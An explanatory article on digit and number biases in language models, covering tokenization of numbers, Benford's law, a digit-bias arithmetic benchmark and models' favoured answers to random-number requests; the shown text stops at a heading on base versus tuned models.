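# Numerical and digit biases in language models and their sources

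## How a language model writes a number, and when a skew is a bias

Language models write some digits and numbers more often than the question warrants. The best-studied cases come from arithmetic and from requests for random numbers. When a model gets a calculation wrong, its answer tends to contain too many small digits, such as 1 and 2. When a user asks for a random number, the reply is very often one of a few numbers, such as 7, 17 or 42. *Digit bias* means writing a digit more or less often than it appears in the correct answers. *Number preference* means uneven probability among numbers that would all be valid answers.

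Understanding either pattern requires some idea of how a language model produces a number. It writes a number piece by piece, as it writes a word, whereas a calculator computes a quantity and then displays it.

### How tokenizers split numbers

At each step, a language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every *token*, or piece of text, that could come next. The fixed list of tokens is the model's *vocabulary*, and the program that cuts text into tokens is the *tokenizer*. It usually keeps a common word as one token and splits a rare word into several.

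Most vocabularies come from a procedure called byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. It does not treat numbers specially. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, numbers got their own tokens haphazardly, so a string such as 710 could have one while 711 did not.

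Developers have since mostly moved to one of two regular schemes. The first gives each digit its own token. The second has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and splits longer numbers into groups of three. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open-weight models use three-digit groups. Schemes can differ within a model family, since Llama 2 split numbers into single digits and Llama 3 does not.

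| Number in the text | Digit by digit (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2) | Chunks of up to three digits (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 · 7 | 17 |
| 578 | 5 · 7 · 8 | 578 |
| 8302080 | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 | 830 · 208 · 0 |

The last row shows how chunks can be misaligned with place value. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits from the left, leaving any one or two spare digits at the end, whereas place value counts from the right. To measure the effect on accuracy, Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also chunk from the left, additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, once as plain digits and once with commas, which force the chunks to break at the thousands. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent. These were the March 2023 versions, long since superseded, but the arithmetic was identical in both conditions and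 only the chunk boundaries differed.

Many vocabularies hold one token for "17" and another for "17" with a space in front. Ansari (2026) warns in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* that scoring only one of them gives a plausible but wrong probability. Other tokenizers give the space its own token. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists the number 10 as one token in Llama-3, two in Qwen2.5 and three in Mistral-7B, where a space marker precedes the digits.

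For anyone studying biases, how a model splits numbers matters most in its output. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses the example 347 + 231 = 578. A chunking model must pick 578 in one step from a thousand possible three-digit strings, while a digit-by-digit model makes three choices, each among ten digits. Random guessing would succeed one time in a thousand in both cases, but training corrects the digit-by-digit model on each digit and the chunking model only on the whole number. To test whether this difference was what mattered, Baeumel and colleagues trained small models of about 3.4 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on three-digit addition, and gave some of them one scheme for the question and the other for the answer. How quickly and reliably the models learned depended on the scheme used for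 the answer. The group also surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models of both kinds without mentioning the difference.

In a digit-by-digit model, a leaning towards the digit 1 can be a leaning towards a single token. In a chunking model, a number that begins with 1 can start with any of 111 tokens (1, 10 to 19, and 100 to 199), so a surplus of leading 1s has to come from many of them at once.

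### One answer, followed through the model

Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, splits numbers into single digits. When prompted with "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30].", it answers 17. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, recorded what happened inside the model on this prompt.

The tokenizer first turns the prompt into tokens, and a table maps each token to a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position that every layer adds its output to. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, each with two parts.

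*Attention* carries information from one position to another. Each layer has multiple attention heads. A head compares the current position with the earlier ones, weights each of them, and adds the resulting mixture of their contents to the residual stream. The "30" in the prompt can therefore affect what the model writes several words later.

The *MLP layer*, which some papers call the feed-forward network or FFN, processes each position separately. It contains thousands of *neurons*. A neuron is an intermediate value, z, paired with a fixed direction, v, and it adds z times v to the residual stream. On this prompt, just before the answer, one neuron in layer 29 (counting from 0) had the value −9.86, so it pushed the stream almost ten units opposite to v. Some neurons have directions that line up with the score of a particular digit, and they raise or lower that digit's chances whenever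 they are active.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the *output matrix*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the *logit*. A formula called the softmax then turns logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 2 higher is about 7.4 times as probable. Researchers measure these differences in *nats*, the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) describe the same route, from the table of vectors through attention and MLP layers to the output matrix, for the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models they tested for digit bias.

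A chat model often writes a few words before the number. In one of Ansari's tests, Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-4B, starts with "Sure" with probability 0.41 when its reasoning mode is off. When Qwen3-4B reaches the point where it must write a digit, "1" is by far the most likely. The number 2 and the numbers from 20 to 29 together get about three ten-millionths of the probability on valid answers. So the model writes "1" and adds that token to the text.

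In the second pass, the new "1" gets its own vector, which goes through all 36 layers while the attention heads read stored results from earlier positions. The two most likely tokens are now 7 and 5. The logit of 7 is higher by 0.39 nat, which makes the odds about 0.60 to 0.40, so a program that always takes the most likely token prints "7". The procedure does not require the model to have represented the 7 in any way when it produced the 1. A third pass must produce something other than a digit for the answer to stay at 17. The probability of a complete number is therefore the product of the token probabilities from several passes, as the section on favoured numbers explains.

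This prompt is atypical. Huang and Liu selected it because changing the value of one neuron switched the answer from 17 to 15, which happened on none of the other prompts in the experiment. The two numbers were nearly tied on this prompt before the change, whereas the median gap between them across all eighteen prompts was 19.8 nats, or odds of several hundred million to one.

The program that picks each token can first adjust the probabilities. *Temperature* is a constant that divides every logit. A value below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely, and a value above 1 makes it less likely. *Truncation* removes the unlikely tokens, so the program picks only from the rest, such as the 40 most likely tokens (top-k) or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent (top-p).

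A *base model* has only been pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, while a *tuned model* has been trained further to follow instructions. Ansari notes that vendors label the two inconsistently. Google adds "-it" to its tuned models and "-pt" to its base ones, but Qwen marks only the base, so plain "Qwen3-4B" is a tuned model.

Researchers need a model's parameters to see its residual stream and neurons, and most leading companies keep those parameters private. Most of the internal evidence on number biases comes from open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. How far this evidence applies to the much larger commercial systems is unknown.

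### When a skew counts as a bias

A skew in a model's output is a bias only if it departs from a *reference distribution*, the distribution that an unbiased model would produce on the same task. For example, there are a hundred ways to add two digits from 0 to 9, and 47 of the answers begin with 1 (the answer 1 itself and everything from 10 to 18). A model that answered them all correctly would write a leading 1 almost half the time, and that skew would not be a bias. The right reference depends on the kind of question the model has to answer.

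Sometimes the true answers are themselves skewed. Populations and economic records tend to follow Benford's law, a pattern in which small leading digits are more common than large ones, so if a user asks for the populations of a hundred towns, many of the correct figures will begin with 1 and few with 9. The model's answers should be compared with the true figures for those towns rather than with Benford's law, because a particular list may not follow it. If every place on the list has between one and two million inhabitants, for example, every correct figure begins with 1. Similarly, if most prices in a catalogue end in 99, a model that copies them correctly will report many nines, and an even spread of final digits would mean it had made errors.

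An arithmetic question has only one right answer, so a model asked to "Solve 81190 divided by 2" should put all its probability on 40595. One mistake cannot reveal a general bias toward a digit. Measuring bias requires a whole set of questions, so that how often the model writes each digit can be compared with how often that digit occurs in the answer key. Shao and colleagues built such a test, with seven kinds of task, more than a thousand questions in each, and answers chosen so that the digits 0 to 9 occur equally often. Each digit's reference share is therefore 10 per cent. This figure is for all the digits pooled together. A test of leading digits alone would need its own count, if only because whole numbers do not start with 0.

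Correct answers also dilute any bias in the errors. Suppose a model gets nine out of ten digits right on such a test, and half of the wrong ones are 1s. The digit 1 then makes up about 14 per cent of the output, which looks like a mild excess over 10 per cent, even though the errors are very strongly biased towards 1.

In the remaining case, every number in a range is valid. Ansari asked for "a random integer between 1 and 30" (and other ranges), and the word "random" implies that the reference is a uniform distribution, in which each of the thirty numbers has an equal chance. Ansari measures the departure from it by *total variation distance*, the share of probability you would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On the near-tie prompt above, where Qwen3-4B puts 0.60 on 17 and 0.40 on 15, the distance from uniform works out to 0.93, close to the maximum of 0.97 for thirty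 numbers.

That prompt, however, asked only for an integer and did not mention randomness. Huang and Liu note that thirty equally valid answers need not be equally probable, and that a model that outputs 17 every time has done what the user asked. When the user simply asks for a number, the uniform distribution is a convenient reference for measuring how uneven the choice is. It becomes a standard the model can fail to meet when the user asks for a random number or relies on the choice being arbitrary, as in breaking a tie.

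Whole numbers and digits need separate reference distributions, even within one task. If a model chose uniformly among the whole numbers from 1 to 30, its answers would begin with 1 in eleven cases out of thirty, with 2 in another eleven, and with 9 in only one. Someone who counted leading digits and expected equal shares would wrongly report a strong bias toward small digits.

Measuring a bias against the right reference does not show where in the model it arises. Suppose the correct answer is 872 and the model writes 172. The calculation may have failed, so that the vectors inside the model never contained the 8. Or they may have contained it, but something nearer the output raised the score of 1 above that of 8. *Encoding* is the presence of information about a number in the model's hidden activations, the values it computes between input and output. *Output bias* is a push towards certain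 digits or numbers that does not depend on the evidence for them in the input. Both can be present at once, because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream. A constant push of 1 nat towards 1 leaves the answer unchanged if the calculation gives 8 a lead of 3 nats, but changes it if the lead is only half a nat. Since a wrong digit fits either explanation, telling them apart requires tests on the activations, which a later section describes.

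## The excess of small digits in arithmetic answers

Shao and colleagues suspected that language models learn to produce too many small digits from their training text, because the numbers people write contain more small digits than large ones. Their paper's title, *Benford's Curse*, refers to Benford's law, which describes this pattern.

### Benford's law

In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the early pages of logarithm tables, which covered numbers beginning with 1, were more worn than the later ones. The physicist Frank Benford rediscovered the pattern in 1938 and checked it on more than twenty collections of data, among them population figures, baseball statistics and numbers from *Reader's Digest* articles. Under the law that now has his name, a number begins with the digit d with probability

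P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the probability of a leading 1 is log10(2), or 30.1 per cent, and the probability of a leading 9 is log10(10/9), or 4.6 per cent. A leading 1 is therefore more than six times as common as a leading 9.

*On the authenticity of COVID-19 case figures* uses steady growth to explain why small leading digits are more common. Suppose a savings account pays 7 per cent a year. The balance takes a little over ten years to grow from 1,000 to 2,000, but only about nineteen months to grow from 9,000 to 10,000. It then takes another ten years to reach 20,000. On a random date, the balance would have a leading 1 about 30 per cent of the time.

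The same reasoning applies even when nothing is growing. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from 1 to 2 takes up 30.1 per cent of the distance from 1 to 10, and the interval from 10 to 20 takes up the same share of the distance from 10 to 100. Numbers spread smoothly over several powers of ten fall into these intervals roughly in proportion to their width, so about 30 per cent of them begin with 1. Steckles (2025), in *Not so random*, therefore ties the pattern to data that span multiple orders of magnitude. Adult heights in centimetres do not span such a range, and nearly all of them begin with 1. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) lists short datasets, artificially generated data and data with specific constraints as further cases where the law may fail.

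Mixing data from different distributions can also produce an excess of small leading digits. *Do Countries Consistently Engage in Misinforming the International Community* cites a proof by the mathematician Theodore Hill that pooled samples from many randomly chosen distributions approach Benford's law, even when the separate distributions do not follow it. Web text resembles such a pool because it contains prices, distances, populations and scores.

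The skew is mostly in the first digit. *Testing for Benford's Law in very small samples* gives the formula: a number begins with the string of digits n with probability log10(1 + 1/n). A number therefore begins with 17 about 2.5 per cent of the time. The probability that the second digit is 0 is the sum of the probabilities for 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, which is 12.0 per cent. The same sum for 9, over 19, 29 and so on up to 99, is 8.5 per cent. Third digits are almost evenly distributed. The last column below shows how often each digit appears across all three positions in a set of three-digit numbers that follow the law.

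| Digit | First digit (%) | Second digit (%) | All digits of three-digit numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 30.1 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 10.9 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 7.6 |

A count of all digits should therefore look much flatter than a count of first digits, and flatter still if the numbers are longer.

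### The digit count in a training corpus

Shao and colleagues checked whether training text has this skew by counting digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection that the Allen Institute for AI released and used to train its OLMo 2 models. They report that the digit frequencies "strongly align with Benford's Law".

The paper first appeared in June 2025, and that version does not specify whether the count covers leading digits or all digits. If it covers leading digits, the corpus resembles most large mixtures of data. If it covers all digits and still matches the first-digit percentages, the corpus contains far more 1s than Benford's law implies, and the excess must have another source. Dates and numbered lists are plausible sources, since recent years begin with 1 or 2, as do 22 of the 31 possible days of the month, and numbered lists start at 1 however short they are. On either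 reading, small digits outnumber large ones in the text, which is all the hypothesis requires. But the difference matters when comparing the size of a model's skew with that of its training data.

### The Digit Bias Benchmark

An ordinary arithmetic test would not reveal a bias toward small digits, because small leading digits are already more common in ordinary answers. Slepkov, Ironside and DiBattista (2015) found that the answers to end-of-chapter exercises in physics and chemistry textbooks conform to Benford's law.

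Shao and colleagues therefore balanced the answer key in their test, the Digit Bias Benchmark. They adapted most of the questions from DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset. The seven tasks are adding or subtracting, multiplying, dividing, evaluating a formula, finding a root to the nearest integer, solving a linear equation and continuing a sequence. Some need one operation ("What is -464 times -3?"), while others need several ("Solve 33*r = 8*r - 137 + 712 for r").

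The group tested six open models. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B write numbers digit by digit, while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B write them in longer chunks. Each model always output its most likely next token, and a DeepSeek model then extracted the final answer from each response.

All six models wrote too many small digits, especially 1. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12 per cent of the digits instead of the expected 10 per cent, while 8 and 9 each made up well under 10 per cent. The table below gives Shao and colleagues' figures for four of the tasks and four of the models. The first number in each cell is the share of 1 among the digits the model wrote, and the number in brackets is the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

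| Model | Evaluate a formula | Linear equation | Nearest integer root | Next term of a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.3 (12.4) | 16.2 (3.3) | 11.9 (0.1) | 11.7 (3.8) |
| Mistral 7B | 15.6 (27.2) | 14.5 (8.4) | 21.6 (0.9) | 11.9 (13.0) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.5 (38.3) | 15.9 (33.8) | 16.3 (19.8) | 14.1 (14.7) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.7 (59.7) | 11.0 (88.9) | 17.5 (12.9) | 11.4 (39.9) |

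All sixteen shares are above 10 per cent, but the size of the excess does not depend only on how often the model fails. Llama 2 and Mistral both got almost every root wrong, yet 1 made up 11.9 per cent of Llama 2's digits on that task and 21.6 per cent of Mistral's.

The digit 1 makes up 11.0 per cent of the digits in Gemma's answers to the equations, close to an equal share of 10 per cent, largely because most of those answers are correct. If every digit was equally common in the 89 per cent of answers it got right, and right and wrong answers were about equally long, then 1 would make up around 19 per cent of the digits in its wrong answers. The same estimate for Qwen2.5 is also about 19 per cent. These estimates are rough because the questions a model gets right may well have different digits from the ones it gets wrong.

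Ten per cent may also not be the right reference for each cell. The June 2025 version, from which these figures come, describes the digits as balanced across the answer sets "collectively". This makes 10 per cent a firm reference only for the tasks taken together, since a single task's key could still have a surplus of 1s. The later NeurIPS abstract by Shao and colleagues describes the digits as balanced within each of the seven tasks.

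For each wrong answer, Shao and colleagues recorded the model's first incorrect digit. If the correct answer is 872 and the model writes 862, the recorded digit is 6. Later digits depend on one that is already wrong, so the first incorrect digit is the clearest evidence of what the model writes when it makes an error. In Mistral 7B's wrong answers, these digits skewed toward small values much more strongly than its digits overall, and the researchers describe their distribution as "closely following Benford's Law".

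The skew at the first wrong digit shows that mistakes favour small digits, but its resemblance to Benford's law does not identify the cause. Benford's percentages apply to the first digit of a number, which is never 0, while the first wrong digit can fall anywhere in the answer and can be 0. Even a model that had learned the law perfectly would not match those percentages here, because the law is nearly flat in the second and third places.

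The last experiment involves almost no arithmetic. Shao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of numbers and asked it to double the last one, which requires copying that number first. When the list ended in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, the model named 1.81 as the last term. When the list ended in 7.43, 8.51, 1.05, it correctly named 1.05. Across the whole test, it identified the last term noticeably more often when the digit it had to produce was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9.

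The group went on to trace the surplus to neurons in the later layers, which a later section examines.

### Other ways to get too many 1s

An answer key in which each digit appears equally often overall can still be uneven at particular positions. This is unavoidable when the answers are whole numbers of more than one digit, because 0 never comes first. If every answer has three digits and 0 makes up a tenth of all digits, then 0 must fill 15 per cent of the second and third places. The other digits can be unevenly placed too. Neither the June 2025 version nor the NeurIPS abstract describes balancing digits by position.

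This matters because models do not always write answers of the right length. Suppose that every correct answer has five digits, that the leading digits follow Benford's law, and that the later places contain fewer 1s to compensate. The digit 1 then makes up 30 per cent of the first places and 5 per cent of each later place, or exactly 10 per cent overall. A model that got every digit right but stopped after three, as someone might round 3.1416 to 3.14, would produce 13.4 per cent 1s and 9.1 per cent 9s, although it had no bias toward 1. That surplus of 1s is about as large as the one in Mistral's answers. The example is artificial, and the real key may be nothing like it, but ruling out this explanation would require a breakdown of the key by position and length.

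Missing zeros are a smaller concern. Models often drop a final zero, writing 7.5 for 7.50, which raises the share of every other digit. But even dropping every 0 would only raise each of the other digits from 10 to 11.1 per cent, including 9 as much as 1. Missing zeros therefore can't fully explain the observed pattern, in which 1 is above 12 per cent and there is a clear shortage of 8s and 9s.

Answers can also be too long. Shao and colleagues print a wrong answer in which the model correctly works out that k is 5856 divided by 366, which is 16, but then writes 161. A comparison from the left finds no mismatch until the final 1, so the extra digit is counted as an error toward 1. Long wrong answers also contribute more digits to a pooled count than short ones. When a model incorrectly solves an equation whose solution is 16, it may give a fraction or a long decimal, and all of those digits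 are counted.

A more serious difficulty is that the benchmark balances the correct answers but not the wrong ones. If a model misreads a factor and then multiplies correctly, it gives the right answer to a different question, and the answers to multiplication questions in general are not balanced. Of the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, eighteen begin with 1 and only three begin with 9. Repeated multiplication and division push the distribution of leading digits closer to Benford's law. A model could therefore produce errors with a Benford-like skew without having learned which digits are common in text, because it made a mistake early and carried out the later steps correctly. The effect would be strongest in tasks with several steps, where an early mistake can carry through more of the calculation, and it would appear at the first wrong digit whenever that digit was the leading one.

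This explanation does not cover copying errors, because copying a number involves no multiplication. Shao and colleagues report that one model restated 14100 as 14110, another changed 1026 to 1126, and another changed 70 to 71. They chose these cases because suppressing a few neurons associated with the digit 1 corrected them, so the wrong digit is expected to be a 1 in each. The cases show that such errors happen, but not that they happen more often with 1 than with other digits.

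The last-term test is better evidence on this point, since it sets up the same copying problem for small and large digits. However, a tendency to pick out small quantities would give the same result as a tendency to write small digits, because among numbers such as 1.05, 1.81 and 8.26, the number with the smallest first digit is also the smallest number. Adding terms like 14.6, which begins with 1 but is larger than 8.26, would separate the two. Higher accuracy on small digits might also mean either that the model copies them better or that it writes them more often regardless of what the list contains, and only the second is an output bias. Measuring how often the model names a term beginning with 1 when the last term begins with another digit would help distinguish these explanations.

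One table would address most of these objections. For each position in the answer, it would list how often the model wrote each digit in place of each other digit. If a model writes 1 in place of 8 much more often than 8 in place of 1, given equal opportunities for both errors, its mistakes lean toward 1 regardless of how often each digit appears in the answer key. Restricting the table to copying questions would remove the skew that multiplication introduces.

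*Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (Ranga, 2026) offers a rival explanation for the excess. Ranga trained language models from scratch on a synthetic language of numbers with known probabilities, then compared what the models had learned with those probabilities. The models were strongly biased towards numbers that often occur inside other numbers, as 17 does inside 175 and 3170. Ranga suggests that ordinary language models may have the same bias. If so, a number could gain probability from appearing inside longer numbers as well as from its own frequency, and counting digits in the corpus would not separate the two effects.

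Shao and colleagues left Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 out of the first-error analysis because these models can write up to three digits in a single token. Both models still produce too many 1s overall, but whether their mistakes begin with small digits has not been measured. Adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that start with each digit could show this.

The omission is awkward because OLMo 2 is the only model in the study whose training corpus, Olmo-Mix-1124, the group counted. The stronger of the two behavioural results is reported for Mistral 7B, which trained on different text, but not for OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the match between corpus and output is a correlation, and that proving a causal link would require changing the training data.

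If the models did learn their surplus of small digits from text, it might help them avoid a few mistakes on homework. The textbook answers that Slepkov and colleagues examined begin with 1 about six times as often as with 8. For a solver that is unsure which of the two comes first, those odds favour 1 by about 1.8 nats. If its calculation favoured 8 by only 1 nat, 1 would still be the better guess on a textbook exercise, but it would be the worse guess on the benchmark, where the two digits are equally common. The surplus counts as a digit bias because it is measured against the benchmark's reference distribution.

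### Other tests of numbers that models write

Researchers have compared models with Benford's law since before chat models existed. Perone, in *Benford's law emerges from deep language model*, reported a correlation between the law and the digit probabilities of an early OpenAI model after certain phrases. Perone (2019), in *Benford law on GPT-2 language model*, repeated the check on the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Perone gave the model a phrase such as "with a population size of" and read off the probability of each digit from 1 to 9 as the next token. Looking at one digit in one place avoids the problems of answer length and extraction. But real populations tend to follow the law too, so the result does not show a bias.

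More recent work has mostly looked at invented data. LSB's *Can AI Invent Realistic Data* (2026), an article from a business school in Luxembourg, describes an experiment in which GPT models generated city populations, web-page visits and company data. Each dataset had 1,000 entries, and the researchers repeated each condition five times. In some prompts they asked only for realistic data, in others they hinted that a few values should be very large, and in others they asked explicitly for a power law, a distribution in which the frequency of a value falls as a fixed power of its size. The prompts that mentioned only realism often gave plausible results, with exponents of about 1.65 for cities, 1.68 for web visits and 1.63 to 1.68 for companies.

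Power laws and Benford's law both describe data with many small values and a few huge ones, but they coincide only when the power law's exponent is 1. If the exponent refers to the probability density, an ideal power law with exponent 1.65 that covers whole powers of ten would give a leading 1 in about 47 per cent of cases and a leading 9 in about 2 per cent. Data can therefore pass the test that LSB describes and still be far from Benford's percentages.

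*SynthCorp* (2026), which presents a platform for building artificial company databases, compares its generated bank transactions with Benford's law. They fit the law more closely than the reference data, which are real transactions from a Czech bank in the 1990s. Since the real transactions depart from the law, the closer fit is not a sign of realism. It is also only weak evidence about language models, because amounts drawn by an ordinary program from a wide distribution would fit the law just as well.

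Benford's law is the wrong standard for some data. Clinical measurements, for example, usually cover a narrow range, so there is no reason to expect their first digits to follow it. The Science Surf blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* notes that the law does not apply to such measurements. It tested the second and third digits of two variables in a clinical trial that ChatGPT made up, and found that some digits were more common than others.

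In all of these comparisons, a chi-square test, the usual way of checking counts against expected shares, will reject almost any exact distribution if the sample is large enough. *Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) makes this point when comparing the first digits of language models' parameters, rather than the digits in the text they write, with Benford's law. It also reports the mean absolute deviation, which is the average gap between the observed and expected shares of the nine digits. With thousands of answers, the size of the gap is more informative than whether a test can detect it.

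Psychologists have faced a similar problem in studying people. People who have to estimate unfamiliar quantities produce numbers that fit Benford's law reasonably well, although fraud investigators often assume that invented figures have fairly even first digits. Because people's answers also depend on what they know about the subject, Burns argues in *Do people fit to Benford's law* for measuring how far their first digits are pulled towards the law, rather than whether they fit it. Burns measures this pull with a contrast weighted by Benford's percentages. The effect sizes were 0.43 to 0.52 in existing datasets and 0.40 in a new task in which people predicted the output of a linear system.

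The same measure would suit arithmetic answers from language models. Most digits in an answer depend at least partly on the question, so a biased model's first digits should fall somewhere between the distribution in the answer key and Benford's law, and the measure would show how far they have shifted toward Benford's law. Researchers could also use it to compare models with different error rates, provided they used only wrong answers and compared them with the correct answers to the same questions.

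## Favoured numbers when every answer is valid

When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, most language models say 7. Between 1 and 100, their usual answers include 37, 42, 47 and 73. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, reports that models almost never answer 1, although the paper infers from Benford's law that 1 would be the usual answer if they simply wrote the number they had seen most often in training.

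### Counting the answers

Coronado-Blázquez asked six models for a random number between 1 and 5, between 1 and 10, and between 1 and 100. Two were commercial models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini, and four were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The study used prompts in seven languages and six temperature settings, with 100 calls for each combination, or 75,600 in all.

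The models most often chose 3 and 4 in the shortest range, 5 and 7 in the middle one, and 37, 47 and 73 in the longest. When asked for a number between 1 and 10, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Phi-4 chose 7 about 80 per cent of the time. The models rarely chose numbers near the ends of a range. With Japanese prompts, for example, only Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose numbers below 20 or above 90 in the longest range.

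The language of the prompt can change the favourite number. When asked for a number between 1 and 10 at the highest temperature, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in all of the English calls, but in only 57 per cent of the French calls and 34 per cent of the Japanese. Llama 3.1 answered 8 most often in Chinese and Russian. Between 1 and 5, Gemini 2.0 answered 1 most often when the prompt was in Japanese, one of the few exceptions to the rule about endpoints.

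Later counts give similar results. The consultancy Springboards asked three chatbots 100 times each for a number between 1 and 10, according to the newsletter The Ruffian. GPT answered 7 in 92 calls, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, made 200 calls to GPT-4o for each range of numbers. When asked for a number between 1 and 10, it answered 7 in 97 per cent of calls. Between 1 and 100, it answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls and gave only 15 of the 100 possible numbers.

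Jang and colleagues then told GPT-4o not to give its favourite number. It never gave the excluded number, but with 42 excluded it answered 37 in 52 per cent of calls, and with 7 excluded it answered 3 in 71 per cent. Five models from other families, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also had favourite numbers between 1 and 100: 73, 47, 53, 42 and, unusually, 1.

### What a sample cannot show

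A hundred calls are enough to show that a model picks 7 unusually often, but too few to distinguish numbers it rarely picks from numbers that failed to come up by chance. A perfectly fair generator called 100 times would miss about 37 of the numbers between 1 and 100. The total variation distance calculated from those counts would be about 0.37, although the generator's true distance from uniform is 0.

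Coronado-Blázquez checked whether sample size mattered by calling GPT-4o-mini in English 1,000 times at each temperature. At a temperature of 0.8, the original 100 calls had produced eight different numbers and the longer run added only two, which suggests that the favourites are stable.

But extra calls cannot show whether the concentration comes from the model's probabilities or from the *decoder*, the program that picks each token. Coronado-Blázquez left top-p and top-k, the settings that remove unlikely tokens, at their defaults. Suppose one model gives 7 a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.999. With top-p set to 0.8, the decoder keeps only the 7 for either model, so both answer 7 on every call.

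### Calculating the probability of each number

Ansari avoids sampling by calculating the probability of every possible answer from the model's logits. This requires an open model. For each number in the range, Ansari appends the number to the prompt, runs the model once, and reads off the probability of each of the number's tokens given the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the model writes those tokens next. Ansari multiplies this by the probability that the model then stops. Because a number can come with or without a space in front, the calculation covers both spellings and adds the results:

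P(n) = sum over both spellings of [product of the token probabilities × probability of stopping]

The stopping probability matters because a model that writes numbers digit by digit has to write the 1 in 17 before the 7. Suppose a model has a 0.90 probability of starting its answer with "1". After the 1, it stops with probability 0.02 and writes "7" with probability 0.60. After 17, it stops with probability 0.98.

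| Answer | Probability of writing the tokens | Probability of stopping there | P(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| 17 | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.529 |

Without the stopping probability, 1 would seem more likely, and the two probabilities would add up to 1.44. Including it makes each P(n) the probability of one complete answer, so the answers don't overlap and their probabilities can be compared. An answer such as "17 is my choice" does not count, because the model keeps writing after the number.

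The calculation is exact only for the spellings and stopping points it includes. Ansari treated a new line as the end of the answer, although a chat model might continue on the next line, and did not repeat the measurements without this rule. The calculation also omits unusual spellings. If a vocabulary has a token for 17, a model could still write "1" and then "7" as separate tokens, and P(17) would not include the probability of that spelling.

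The *valid mass* is the sum of P(n) over every number in the range, which is the probability that the model replies with only a number from that range. Dividing each P(n) by the valid mass gives the distribution among valid answers, which Ansari compares with the uniform distribution.

A low valid mass can make this distribution misleading. Among the models that Ansari measured between 1 and 30, the base version of Mistral 7B seems the most uniform, but its valid mass is 0.027, so the distribution describes less than 3 per cent of what the model writes. Ansari therefore left out cases with a valid mass below 0.10. Qwen3 models begin with a block of reasoning by default, so the chance of an immediate number is practically zero. Ansari closed that block in advance, so the Qwen3 results apply only with reasoning off.

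For a range of N numbers, the total variation distance from uniform is

TV = ½ × sum over n of |P(n) / valid mass − 1/N|

The formula halves the sum because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, as an excess on some numbers and a shortage on others. A model that always gives the same answer has the maximum distance, 1 − 1/N, because a fair generator would also give that answer 1/N of the time. The maximum is 0.80 for numbers from 1 to 5, 0.967 for 1 to 30, and 0.99 for 1 to 100.

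To measure the decoder's effect, Ansari used the stored logits from the same run to recalculate the distributions under 29 combinations of temperature and truncation. For the range 1 to 30, top-p truncation at 0.95 with a temperature of 1 increased the distance from uniform by a median of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.082. The median distance for tuned models was 0.739 without truncation, so nearly all of the concentration comes from the models' own probabilities.

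To check the method, Ansari sampled 5,000 answers from Qwen3-0.6B in one condition. The most likely answer was 15, which had a calculated probability of 0.579 and made up 0.587 of the sample. Ansari did not run this check on any other model. Ansari also ran many of the models on a second machine that stored numbers in a different 16-bit format. The most likely number was the same on both machines in 96 per cent of 3,715 comparisons. In most of the others, two numbers were almost tied, and a rounding difference was enough to change which one came first.

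### Base models compared with tuned models

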